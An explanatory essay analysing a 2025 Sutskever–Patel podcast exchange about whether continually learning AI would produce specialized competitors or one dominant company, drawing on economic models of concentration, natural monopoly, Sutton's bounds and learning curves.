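# Whether Continually Learning AI Would Produce Specialized Competitors or a Winner-Take-All Market

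## The disagreement between Sutskever and Patel

In artificial intelligence, continual learning means that a system improves from experience after it is deployed and keeps those improvements when a session ends. People learn this way. A lawyer in her third year is worth far more to a firm than she was in her first month, mostly because of the work she has done since. Today's commercial AI models do little of this. Some researchers expect advanced AI to do a great deal of it, learning a job at the workplace much as a new employee does.

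Companies that build continually learning AI might each come to lead in a different field, because mastering litigation takes different experience from mastering chip design. Or the first company with a working learner might put copies of it into every kind of job and take most of the revenue. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever expects the companies to specialize. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put the case for a single winner to him in a conversation that Patel published on 25 November 2025 as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The exchange lasts about four minutes and neither man came with a worked-out model, but they raise most of the factors that the outcome depends on.

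### How today's models learn

A current AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Whatever the network retains from its training is stored in those weights. Developers set them in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the network predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly more accurate. Sutskever told Patel that this stage is strong because it uses so much data and because nobody has to think hard about which data to use.

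In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the network a problem, the network takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, and a grader scores the result. That score becomes the training signal for every step. In the basic version of the method, the network learns nothing from a long task until it has proposed a complete answer. Developers also choose the problems, and Sutskever suspected that they did so partly with the published tests in mind, which would help explain why the models of 2025 did so much better on tests than in practical work.

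After training, the developer usually freezes the weights and deploys the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and a popular model has many running at once, typically with identical weights. An instance that spends a day working with an accounting firm's records ends with the same weights it started with. New documents and instructions go into the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), described the context window as a disconnected text window that disappears when the conversation ends.

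Developers have ways around the problem. They make context windows longer, so that an instance can work with a whole software project at once. They also let the system write notes to a file and read them back in a later session. A note that a client wants figures in euros will stay useful for years, and a system that keeps good notes already has a modest form of continual learning. Skill is harder to write down. An experienced editor could spend a week listing her rules and her successor would still lack her judgement. Developers can also collect records of use and train the next version of the model on them. This changes the weights, but on the developer's schedule and after the job that produced the records is over.

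Patel illustrated what is missing with the example of a senior researcher, who teaches junior ones by talking with them, showing them code and letting them see how he thinks. They pick up his way of working without anyone having to build a graded exercise for each lesson. Patel treated this as a separate problem from sample efficiency, which is how many examples a learner needs. Sutskever attributed the trouble to generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases, and said models are "dramatically worse than people" at it. He said a teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, largely because the teenager can tell at every moment how the driving is going. Researchers call such a learned estimate a value function. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

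A full continual learner would therefore improve as it worked, from few examples and without a purpose-built grader, and keep the improvement. Because it is software, its developer might also pool what many instances had learned, although how well this would work is an open technical question.

### Sutskever's company and the eager student

Sutskever co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left some months after taking part in the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a sceptical commentary on the conversation with Patel, gives this outline of his career. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross left for Meta a year later,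 after Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. SSI describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in the announcement of its partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia (NVIDIA, 2026).

Continual learning bears on what kind of product that would be. Sutskever argued to Patel that two terms had misled the field. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, caught on as a reaction to narrow programs that could beat a chess champion and do nothing else. "Pre-training" then seemed to deliver that generality, because more of it made models better at nearly everything. Together, the terms led the field to see the goal as a finished mind able to do any job on the day of its release. Sutskever said that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up for it by learning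 as they go.

Sutskever imagines producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first, and its developer would send it off to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do every job. Sutskever agreed, and also agreed that it would join an organisation the way a human worker does. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

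SSI has shown the public nothing of the kind. According to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026), the company had released no model, product, paper or demonstration as of 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding. It has raised about $8 billion in three rounds and has a staff of roughly 50, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The latest round was Nvidia's investment in July 2026, which eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts at $5 billion. The deal also gives SSI about ten times its previous computing power. Sutskever said at the time that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", and Nvidia says it invested after getting a rare look at that research. This is some evidence that the research is promising, though Nvidia may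 also have invested because it supplies the chips SSI will use.

In August 2026 SSI seemed about to break its silence. Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides has a stake in SSI, had said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model that month. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described what followed in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model release of the year, which he did not name. The same day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes reported speculation that SSI's model could update its own weights while reading a document. August ended without a launch, and more rumours in October came to nothing.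 In mid-November, FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) put the chance of any release or announcement before the new year at 5%.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether SSI has a continual learner. The company's position is also odd given Sutskever's belief in learning on the job, since a developer that has deployed nothing gains no experience from deployment. Sutskever told Patel, though, that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence would involve a gradual release.

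### The exchange

About half an hour before the two men discussed who would profit, Patel had argued from the student picture that if instances of one model learned different jobs across the economy, and the developer then merged what they had learned, the result would be a single model that could do every job. He thought this would amount to superintelligence even if the system never improved its own learning algorithm, and he noted that humans cannot merge their minds. Sutskever replied with a forecast of very rapid economic growth, faster in countries with friendlier rules, but neither accepted nor disputed the merging. A little later he said that several such AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time.

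Patel asked why the benefits would spread at all. He said that, by default, one would expect the gains to go to whichever company got the learning loop working first, because that company would own the model that was accumulating the skills and knowledge.

Sutskever replied that, historically, when one company produces an advance, others scramble and produce something similar after a while, and competition then pushes prices down. He expected the same with human-like learners. This pattern alone does not settle whether the companies would sell the same thing, but he also argued that "competition loves specialization." If one company were making large profits from its learners, a newcomer would compete by finding a different niche, as happens in markets and in evolution. One AI company might be much better in some complicated area of economic activity, another in a different area, and a third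 "really good at litigation".

Patel asked whether human-like learning contradicted this, since a system that can learn anything has no obvious reason to stay in a niche. Sutskever conceded that companies could in principle follow each other into new fields, but he pointed to how much compute and experience that would take. The leader in one field has used a lot of both to become phenomenal at it, while another company has used as much on something else. A company looking up at a rival's position would say, in his words, "I don't want to start learning what you've learned."

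Patel next objected that companies can start on different branches only if many of them have the learner at the same time. If one company has it first, it has no competitors on the other branches, and having an instance learn every job in the economy "seems tractable for a company".

Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. He cited the old joke that theory and practice are the same in theory but not in practice. He did not say which step of the argument he expected to fail.

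Patel then asked what one would gain from a million copies of Sutskever on a server. Sutskever answered that returns would diminish because "you want people who think differently". He was talking about research, where near-identical minds tend to have the same ideas, and not about the argument he had left unanswered. Two identical instances, one in a law office and one on a chip design team, would soon have quite different experience to contribute, so his remark weakens the idea of an instance in every job less than it might seem to.

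### What kind of forecast it was

Sutskever qualified his forecast of specialization by saying that he was describing "the good world". He began to define this as a world with powerful human-like learners that are also something more, but broke off before saying what. Judging by the rest of the interview, he probably meant AI that cares about people or about sentient life in general. It is unclear how much the phrase limits his forecast, since he had opened with a plain prediction, "Here is what I think is going to happen". If the forecast applies only to the good world, a winner-take-all market would mean that the good world had not come about, and would not refute the forecast.

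Sutskever's other qualification was that a superintelligent AI can be designed to be "useful and narrow at the same time", and that there could be many narrow ones. This specialization would come from design rather than competition. A litigation system that its developer has deliberately restricted to litigation stays in that field whatever rivals do. Patel's objection doesn't apply to such a system, since it assumes a learner free to learn anything. But if a general learner earns more, the developer needs some reason to keep building narrow systems. Sutskever said elsewhere in the interview that a cap on the power of the strongest systems would be helpful, but that he was not sure how to bring one about.

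Sutskever also said that the strategies of the AI companies would converge as AI grew more powerful. Patel took this to mean that they would all arrive at the same technical solution, but Sutskever explained that he had chiefly meant alignment strategy, the question of what a company should try to make its AI care about. He firmly expected companies to realise that they were striving for the same thing, but said only that their technical approaches would "probably" converge eventually too. Once one company released a human-like learner, he said, the others would know that something different was possible but not how to do it.

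Only the weaker expectation, that companies will converge on method, has much bearing on the market. Companies could agree completely on what a superintelligence should care about while one of them did all the business. Convergence on method would give rival companies their own continually learning AIs, which Sutskever's argument needs. But those AIs would no longer differ in method, so he would have to rely on their separate experience to keep them different.

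### The two arguments as premises

Sutskever's argument, with the steps he left unsaid filled in, runs as follows.

1. Several developers will have human-like learners, because they get there at about the same time or because rivals reproduce the first one's advance.
2. Becoming outstanding in a field takes a large investment of compute and experience, even for a system that could learn any field.
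3. A rival cannot obtain the results of that investment without making most of it again.
4. A developer facing an established leader in one field will therefore do better to invest in another.
5. No single developer can make all of these investments ahead of the others, or none will choose to.

If all five premises hold, different developers end up leading in different fields. Sutskever stated most of this outright, but he left out the fifth premise, which is the one Patel attacked.

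Patel was pressing a guest with questions and did not commit himself to a forecast. The argument behind his questions, including what he had said earlier about merging, comes to this:

1. One developer will have a working human-like learner well before any rival.
2. That learner can learn any job that a person can learn.
3. The developer can afford to have an instance learning in every job, and employers will let it in.
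4. The developer can combine what the instances learn into one model.
5. The developer keeps the gains, because rivals cannot cheaply copy what the model has learned and customers cannot withhold it.

These premises imply that one developer leads nearly everywhere. This conclusion depends less on the fourth premise than its prominence in the interview suggests. A company whose instances never shared what they learned would still own the best AI lawyer and the best AI chip designer if it started both before anyone else. Combining what they learn would let progress in one field speed up progress in the next, which would make a short head start matter more.

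Sutskever and Patel both think that the learner could master any job and that experience accumulates into something valuable. Sutskever offered the high cost of mastery as his reason for expecting specialists, but that cost does not in itself favour either side. If a rival must spend heavily to match the leading company in litigation, the expense protects that company equally well whether it does only litigation or got into every field first. Whether the expense ends up protecting specialists or one company in every field depends on the length of the head start and on how quickly one developer can spread across the economy.

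Two of Sutskever's assumptions are also in some tension. He needs a learner good enough to transform the economy, but he also needs fields that are still expensive to master, and the faster a system learns, the less a newcomer has to spend to enter an occupied field. Both assumptions can hold for people, since a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours would still need many years to become a surgeon. It is less clear whether both would hold for software that can run many instances at once.

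Sutskever's historical evidence doesn't fit either specialized competition or a winner-take-all market especially well. He says that when AI companies have copied one another's advances, they have produced "similar things" and cut their prices. If the same pattern held for human-like learners, a handful of companies would sell much the same AI worker for every job.

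## What counts as specialization and what counts as winner-take-all

Four market outcomes are worth distinguishing, including one that Sutskever and Patel didn't argue about, in which a handful of companies sell much the same AI worker for every job. All four concern developers, meaning companies that build and train their own AI, so a legal start-up that rents another company's model doesn't count as one.

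In a winner-take-all market, one developer leads in nearly every field and takes most of the revenue. In a generalist oligopoly, a few developers compete in nearly every field. In a market of specialized competitors, different developers lead in different fields. The remaining possibility is a market of near-identical suppliers, where customers treat the products as interchangeable and competition has driven prices down to cost.

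Whether AI companies count as specialists or generalists depends on how far each one leads in its best field. Three generalists will rarely be equally good at everything. If one is slightly ahead in law and another slightly ahead in medicine, law firms and hospitals can still bargain by threatening to switch, and the market is an oligopoly. Companies count as specialists only when their leads are large enough to decide where most customers in a field buy.

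"Cost" also needs to be defined carefully, because creating an AI model costs far more than running another copy of it. In *The Biotechnology Sector*, a study of genetically modified crops, Sheldon (2008) explained why this matters. If several firms sell identical products and undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of making one more unit, none recovers its sunk costs, which a firm cannot get back by leaving the market, and only one firm can survive. Near-identical suppliers can therefore last only if their prices also cover development, or if somebody keeps paying for development for other reasons.

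### Measuring concentration

Economists and regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market with four firms whose shares are 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with only one firm scores 10,000. The department generally considers a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that.

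Suppose an economy has ten fields of equal size and ten developers, each with one field to itself. Every developer has 10 percent of the economy, so the economy-wide score is 10 × 10² = 1,000, at the bottom of the moderate band. But the score within each field is 10,000, because a law firm that wants an AI lawyer can buy it from only one developer. Three equal generalists, by contrast, would each have a third of every field and of the whole economy, so both scores would be about 3,333.

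| Example with ten equal fields | Score across the economy | Score inside each field |
|---|---|---|
| One developer has everything | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Three equal generalists | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Ten specialists, each alone in its field | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten specialists, each with 55% of its own field and 5% of every other | 1,000 | 3,250 |
| Twenty equal, near-identical suppliers | 500 | 500 |

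Specialized competitors, then, may not compete with one another at all. If the monopolist in law bought the monopolist in medicine, the economy-wide score would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, but lawyers and hospitals would have no fewer choices, since each already had only one supplier. In Sutskever's account, most of the competition happens while companies are choosing their niches. Afterwards, the main limit on the litigation leader's prices is the chance that another company will learn litigation, and Sutskever's argument depends on that learning being expensive. Customers could easily be better off with three generalists, even though the economy-wide score would then be more than three times as high.

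Milder specialization avoids much of this problem. In the table's fourth example, each leader has 55 percent of its field and nine rivals share the rest, so the score within each field is nearly the same as it would be with three generalists. Whether specialization would spread power widely depends partly on how strong the second-best supplier in each field would be.

### Capability, sales and profit

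A company can win by having the most capable AI, the most sales or the most profit, and a different company could lead in each. Patel asked who would get the gains, and Sutskever's answer was partly about capability and partly about prices.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) argues that small organizations already build models that excel in particular domains but fail to attract users, because people prefer a single interface that does everything. If that preference persists, the company with the best AI lawyer could have hardly any clients.

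A company can also make all the sales and earn nothing beyond its costs. *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (Joskow, 2007) presents the standard model of this, which economists call a contestable market. Suppose a sole supplier of AI labour has fixed costs of $10 billion a year, sells 10 billion hours of work and spends another $1 to run each hour. Its average cost is $2 an hour. If it charges more, a rival with the same technology can undercut it and take every customer, so it charges $2, keeps the whole market and breaks even.

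This only works if a rival can enter and leave the market without losing money, which seems unlikely with continually learning AI. A developer that spent a year teaching its AI litigation and then gave up would have trouble recovering what it had spent. Challengers have to consider that risk, which gives an established leader some room to charge more than its costs.

Profit may also end up with companies that don't build models. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that freely available models have turned the underlying technology into a commodity and that companies building applications on top of it are displacing the developers. But Grogan makes an exception for data accumulated through particular deployments, saying that if the developers have any lasting data advantage, it comes from there. A continual learner would collect that kind of data, so the argument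 is much weaker for continual learners than for today's frozen models.

### Specialized models, specialized firms and deliberate limits

Quirke and colleagues want to replace the single general-purpose model with thousands of specialist models and a "router" that sends each query to the most suitable one. They think no single model can be best at every task, and compare using one for everything to asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery. They also say specialists are easier to repair, because correcting a general model in one domain often makes it worse in another.

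Even if all of this is right, it may have little effect on who owns the market. One developer could own the AI lawyer, the AI chip designer and the router that chooses between them, just as one hospital employs both a general practitioner and a neurosurgeon. The market would still be winner-take-all. For the economy to have specialized competitors, something must stop one company from owning all the good specialists. Quirke and colleagues hope that routers will open the market to small model-builders, but that depends on whether the router's operator accepts other companies' models.

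Participants in the debate also tend to confuse the deliberately narrow systems that Sutskever mentioned with general learners whose developers keep them in one field because strong rivals occupy the others. If the leader in a neighbouring field collapsed, a developer that had stayed out because of competition would move in as fast as it could, while one with a deliberately narrow system would have to change the design first.

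In a market of specialized competitors, every leading system might be a fully general learner that happens to have worked in only one field, so people who want narrow AI for safety reasons shouldn't count on competition to supply it. A single developer could also dominate a hundred fields by selling a separate narrow system for each.

### When one company is cheaper than several

Whether one company ends up in many fields depends partly on cost. Economies of scale exist when producing more of something lowers its average cost. If C(q) is the cost of producing the quantity q, then for any λ greater than 1,

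C(λq) < λC(q).

With economies of scale, doubling output less than doubles the total cost. Joskow's simplest case is a firm with a fixed cost F and a cost c for each unit. Its average cost is F/q + c, which falls as output q grows. AI fits this pattern well because, as *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) points out, a model is costly to develop and cheap to replicate.

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make two different products more cheaply than two separate firms could. For quantities x and y of the two products,

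C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y).

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole demand Q more cheaply than several firms could, however they divided it among themselves:

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ), where q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ = Q.

Economies of scale up to the full level of demand are enough to make a single-product industry a natural monopoly. For several products, Sharkey (2018) states in *Subadditivity* that a natural monopoly must have economies of scope, and that economies of scale are neither necessary nor sufficient. Joskow shows why scale is not enough with the cost function C = x + y + (xy)^⅓, where x and y are the quantities of two products. One unit of each costs 3, and eight units of each cost 20, which is less than eight times as much, so there are economies of scale. But two firms that each made eight units of one product would spend only 16 in total, because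 making the products together adds a cost that separate firms avoid. An AI that got worse at medicine as it learned law would have costs of this kind, so specialists would be cheaper.

AI developers have a large shared cost as well, because a company has to build a learner before the learner can master anything. Suppose building it costs $10 billion, mastering each of ten fields costs another $1 billion, and running costs are negligible. One developer could cover all ten fields for $20 billion, while ten specialists, each building its own learner, would spend $110 billion. If the figures were reversed, so that the learner cost $1 billion and each field cost $10 billion, the single developer would spend $101 billion and the specialists would still spend $110 billion. The single developer would save only about 8 percent, and the inefficiency of running ten very different businesses might cancel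 out that saving.

Sutskever emphasises how expensive it is to master each field, which puts him closer to the second set of figures. Patel's idea of merging what instances learn would change the calculation again, because experience in one field would make the next cheaper to master. In both versions of the example, having two companies master the same field is wasteful. Economies of scale favour having few suppliers in each field, and if there are also economies of scope, they favour having the same supplier in all of them.

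A market doesn't necessarily reach the cheapest arrangement. Joskow stresses that several firms may survive in a natural monopoly and compete imperfectly, at a higher total cost than a single firm would incur. Predicting how many survive requires looking at what firms spend to get ahead of each other.

### Sutton's result

The economist John Sutton studied this question in two books. The simplest case is an industry where every entrant pays the same unavoidable sunk cost. In the version that Sheldon works through, firms with identical products choose how much to produce, and with N firms in a market of total sales S, each earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost ε. Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers the cost, which gives

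N = √(S/ε).

Bigger markets support more firms. If the sunk cost is $1 billion and sales over the same period are $100 billion, the market supports ten firms, and if sales grow to $400 billion, it supports twenty.

In many industries, though, firms can choose to spend more on research or advertising to win customers. Fariñas (2009), in *El análisis de la estructura de los mercados*, recounts Sutton's history of frozen food in the United States. Many companies entered the business from the 1930s, then raised their advertising to outdo one another until mid-ranked companies became less profitable and a small group with strong brands came to dominate. In such industries, market growth leads firms to spend more, and the number of firms may stop rising.

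In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended this to industries made up of several submarkets, each with its own line of research. His parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well it pays for one firm to spend far more on research than many small rivals that each do a little. α is high if the big spender can win enough business to cover the cost of its research, however many small rivals it faces. That depends on how much customers value the improvement and on how the submarkets are linked. Research on one product may help with another, or two products may be close enough substitutes that improving one takes customers from the other.

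Heavy research spending therefore doesn't always lead to a concentrated industry. If research is effective but the submarkets have little to do with one another, a firm can spend heavily on its own product without threatening anyone else's. Sutton classed pharmaceuticals as a low-α industry despite its large research budgets. According to Vahaly's review, also called *Technology and Market Structure*, Sutton's main example of a high-α industry was colour film.

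Sutton expressed the result as a lower bound. If h is the share of industry sales that comes from the largest product category, the leading firm's share of the industry must be at least α × h. With α at 0.6 and a single product category, the leader must have at least 60 percent. With ten equal categories the minimum is 6 percent, and ten specialists with 10 percent each would satisfy it. (Weaker links would also reduce α, which would lower the minimum further.)

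Sheldon thinks the seed industry may show what happens when separate lines of research become connected. In the 1980s agricultural biotechnology had many small start-ups. In the 1990s companies began tailoring the genes of crops, which required combining the genes, methods of inserting them and high-quality plant stock. Large companies bought the start-ups, and from 1998 six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of US trials of genetically modified crops. Sheldon offers this as a plausible reading of the history rather than a test. Marín and Siotis (2007) tested Sutton's predictions on the chemical industry in *Innovation and Market Structure* and found strong support. The minimum level of concentration was higher in markets with more intensive research, and in those markets it rose with the share of sales that came from one product.

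The theory is harder to apply to an industry that does not exist yet. In "Technological concentrations" (2000), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, Qing Wang and Nick von Tunzelmann objected that nobody can measure α directly and that product boundaries do not match technological ones. Their example was a maker of lathes for sewing-machine factories, which may find it easier to make lathes for bicycle factories than grinding tools for its existing customers. AI could have the same problem. A system that has learned to review contracts for law firms might move into corporate purchasing more easily than into courtroom argument, even though law firms would consider courtroom argument the closer task. "Litigation" and "medicine" are names for groups of customers, which may be quite different from the fields that matter for learning.

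### The dispute in Sutton's terms

Sutskever and Patel can be read as disagreeing about how strongly fields are linked. If a year of experience in litigation does little to improve an AI's chip design, a developer that leads in one field has little advantage in the other, and specialists can coexist. But if the developer can merge what its instances learn into a model that is better at everything, spending in one field brings returns in all of them, and the minimum level of market concentration rises.

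The links between customers are probably weaker, since a better AI lawyer does not reduce a chip company's need for an AI engineer. But companies might prefer to hire all their AI workers from one supplier, as Quirke and colleagues' account of user habits suggests. If so, a supplier that excels in one field would find it easier to win customers in others, even if no knowledge carried over.

Knowing whether links are strong or weak doesn't fully settle the outcome. If links are strong and nearly all sales fall into one product category, such as a general AI worker, h is close to 1. With α at 0.4, the leader must then have at least about 40 percent of the market, which leaves room for a second and third generalist. The minimum is lower if sales are spread over several categories. If links are weak, the market can divide among specialists but doesn't have to. Sheldon notes that when products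 differ, separate firms may enter each submarket or the same firms may enter all of them.

Patel's argument also rejects one of Sutton's assumptions. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* points out that Sutton derived the lower bound for an industry that firms can freely enter. Patel starts from a period in which nobody else can enter, because only one developer has a working learner. During that period, the developer could occupy even unconnected fields. Weak links between fields would help rivals only later, when a company that had built its own learner could challenge the leader in one field without matching it in the rest.

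## Why the cost of learning a field might keep rivals apart

Sutskever's forecast depends on which field a latecomer would choose for its AI to study. If a company has built its own human-like learner but another developer already leads in litigation, Sutskever expects the company to pick another field. He explained why in only a few sentences, but the reasoning is fairly standard economics, and economists have modelled most of its parts.

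### The latecomer's choice

Suppose that mastering a field costs $1 billion, and that a company with no competitors there would earn $3 billion from it before subtracting that cost. If the latecomer learns litigation as well as the leader, law firms will have two equally good AI lawyers to choose from. The two companies could then undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of running an instance. In that case, the latecomer would earn back none of its $1 billion. If it had spent the same amount mastering a field with no competitors, such as tax accounting, it would have earned $3 billion.

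The latecomer can't count on the leader to withdraw. The leader has already paid its $1 billion and would recover little of it by leaving, unless it could sell what its AI had learned. It therefore does better to stay as long as the price is above its running cost, even if that price would have been too low to justify entering. A latecomer that understands this will expect a long price war.

Two other remarks by Sutskever fit this reconstruction. He told Patel that if current methods stalled, the AI companies would all look very similar. He thought they could still have "stupendous" revenue but perhaps not profits, because they would have to work hard to differentiate themselves. Later, talking about AI agents rather than companies, he said that "the natural response to competition is to try to be different". An agent that sees others trying one approach to a problem has a reason to try another.

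This works best when companies choose in turn and can see what the others have chosen. Suppose instead that two companies choose simultaneously. Litigation is worth $3 billion to a sole supplier and tax accounting $2 billion, either costs $1 billion to master, and two companies in the same field earn nothing back. Each would prefer litigation if the other stayed out of it. If neither knows what the other will do, the only stable pair of identical strategies has each choosing litigation 60 percent of the time. They would then choose the same field 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Real companies would hear about one another's plans and choose the same field less often, but the most lucrative fields would probably attract several developers before anyone had a clear lead.

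### How far behind is a latecomer?

The example so far treats mastery as something a company either has or lacks. In practice a latecomer could buy half as much experience as the leader and be somewhat worse. A learning curve shows how much worse. In its usual form,

e(n) = a·n^(−b),

where e(n) is the error rate after n units of experience, a is the error rate after the first unit, and b determines how quickly errors fall. A unit could be a thousand contracts reviewed. Doubling n multiplies the error rate by 2^(−b), however much experience the learner already has. If each doubling cuts errors by 20 percent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

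A leader with 1,024 units of experience has gone through ten doublings, so its error rate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting level. A rival with 512 units has gone through nine.

| Units of experience | Error rate as a share of the initial rate | Compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.7% | the same |
| 512 | 13.4% | 25% higher |
| 256 | 16.8% | 56% higher |
| 128 | 21.0% | 95% higher |
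| 64 | 26.2% | 144% higher |

The leader's first 512 units removed almost 87 percent of its initial errors, and its next 512 removed less than another 3 percent. A rival would therefore need all 1,024 units to match the leader, but could get fairly close with half as many. Sutskever pictured a company seeing that a leader had become "phenomenal" and deciding not to follow. On this curve, the company could stop short of matching the leader, and whether it should follow at all depends on how much customers care about the remaining gap.

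Customers will care more about a gap in experience when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an inexperienced AI misses something important in 20 percent of the contracts it reviews. The leader's rate is then about 2.1 percent, and the rate for a rival with half its experience is about 2.7 percent. If a miss costs the client $1,000, the rival's extra misses cost about $5 per contract, and the rival can win the client by charging $6 less. If a miss costs $1 million, the extra misses cost more than $5,000 per contract, and the rival may lose the business even if it works for free.

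Long tasks also magnify small differences. If both systems began with a 10 percent chance of error at each step, the leader would now complete 100 steps without a mistake 34 percent of the time, and the rival 26 percent. Direct contests may magnify the differences further. A client in a lawsuit wants a better lawyer than the other side has, and would pay a lot for a slight edge. Litigation, Sutskever's own example, is therefore one of the fields where the second-best system is likely to be worth least. A lead in bookkeeping for small shops would be much harder to defend.

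The gap may also shrink. If the leader and the rival with half its experience each gain another 1,024 units, the rival's error rate will be about 10 percent higher than the leader's. It stays 25 percent higher only if the leader keeps gaining experience twice as fast as the rival.

Nobody knows what the curve would look like for a continual learner. A faster learner would need less experience to reach any given standard. If its errors halved with each doubling of experience, it would need only about 9 units, instead of 1,024, to cut its error rate to 11 percent of the initial level. But a rival with half the leader's experience would then make twice as many errors, so a leader that kept learning could stay further ahead. If errors eventually stopped falling, as they might in a routine job, latecomers would catch up completely.

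### Competing without matching the leader

A latecomer that gets very close to the leader may end up worse off. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) explains why with a simple model. Firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their product, then set prices. All customers prefer better quality, but richer customers will pay more for it. Higher quality costs the firms nothing, up to a fixed maximum. If two firms both chose the maximum, their products would be identical and competition would drive the price down to the cost of production, which is zero in the model. So one firm chooses the best quality, the other chooses something worse, and both make money.

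A numerical example from their equations shows how much the difference in quality matters. Suppose the richest customer has three times the income of the poorest, and the best product has a quality of 2 on a scale where going without is 1. If the weaker firm's product has a quality of 1.5, the better firm serves five-sixths of the customers and the weaker firm the rest. If the weaker firm raises its quality to 1.9, each firm keeps the same share of customers, but the better firm's revenue falls by 80 percent and the weaker firm's by 84 percent because they compete harder on price. If the weaker firm raises its quality to 2, neither firm earns anything.

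This supports Sutskever's view that companies profit from being different, but not his view of how they would differ, since both firms are in the same market. A latecomer to litigation could avoid a price war by offering a cheap AI lawyer for small disputes and leaving the largest cases to the leader. It wouldn't have to learn another field, such as chip design or medicine.

There may be room for only a few such companies. Shaked and Sutton consider a market in which the richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. If three or more firms enter, at least two end up offering the best quality and no firm earns anything. If entry costs anything, exactly two firms enter. That number is specific to their model, but a field could plausibly have two suppliers where Sutskever's argument would suggest a single leader.

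### Learning curves and dominance

In that model, a firm chooses its quality. Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, studied competition between firms whose unit costs depend on how much they have already produced. He compared firms that fix their plans at the outset with firms that can respond to a rival's progress. When firms can respond, a firm can sell more early on, at a lower price, partly to discourage others from investing later. Spence also examined learning that spills over from one firm to another. In models of this kind, newcomers generally face high barriers when learning stays inside the firm and much lower ones when it spreads.

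A head start in experience doesn't always lead to dominance. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) analysed two firms that sell somewhat different products and compete on price for one buyer after another. Each sale gives the winner experience, which lowers its costs. Cabral and Riordan found conditions under which the leader's dominance reinforces itself, but they also constructed examples in which dominance does not increase, even when a firm learns everything it can from its first two sales.

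They also found that when a leader's advantage grows with the length of its lead, learning makes the firms worse off but society better off. This is probably because both firms recognize the value of early sales and cut prices to win them, until they have given most of the later profit away to customers. Two AI companies competing in litigation from the start could end up this way, when both would have been better off in separate fields. The leader may also be able to price so low that the weaker firm gives up, if that firm has continuing costs it can avoid by shutting down. A latecomer may therefore avoid an occupied field even if it expects to become nearly as good as the leader.

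### What happened in memory chips

Computer memory chips are a real example of a product with a steep learning curve. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90 percent of its output can be defective, but with practice that share can fall below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. They found that costs fell by an average of about 20 percent with each doubling of experience, the same rate as in the example above.

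Chip makers competed directly despite the learning curve. One firm would typically introduce a new generation of chips and have the market to itself for a while, but it often faced as many as 20 competitors later. On average, 18 firms made each type of chip, although the products were so alike that they sold at nearly the same price. By the logic of the latecomer's choice, most of those firms should have stayed out.

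Spillovers are probably part of the explanation. Irwin and Klenow treated a firm's effective experience as its own past output plus a fraction of everybody else's, and estimated that fraction at about 0.3. A firm learned roughly three times as much from making a chip as from a rival's making one. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so firms usually got more of their experience from others' production than from their own. It made no clear difference whether the other firm was in the same country.

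If AI experience leaked at the same rate, entry would be much easier. A newcomer with no experience would benefit from 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307, of the leader's units, and would start with an error rate only 47 percent above the leader's. To narrow that gap to 25 percent, it would need about 240 units of its own instead of 512.

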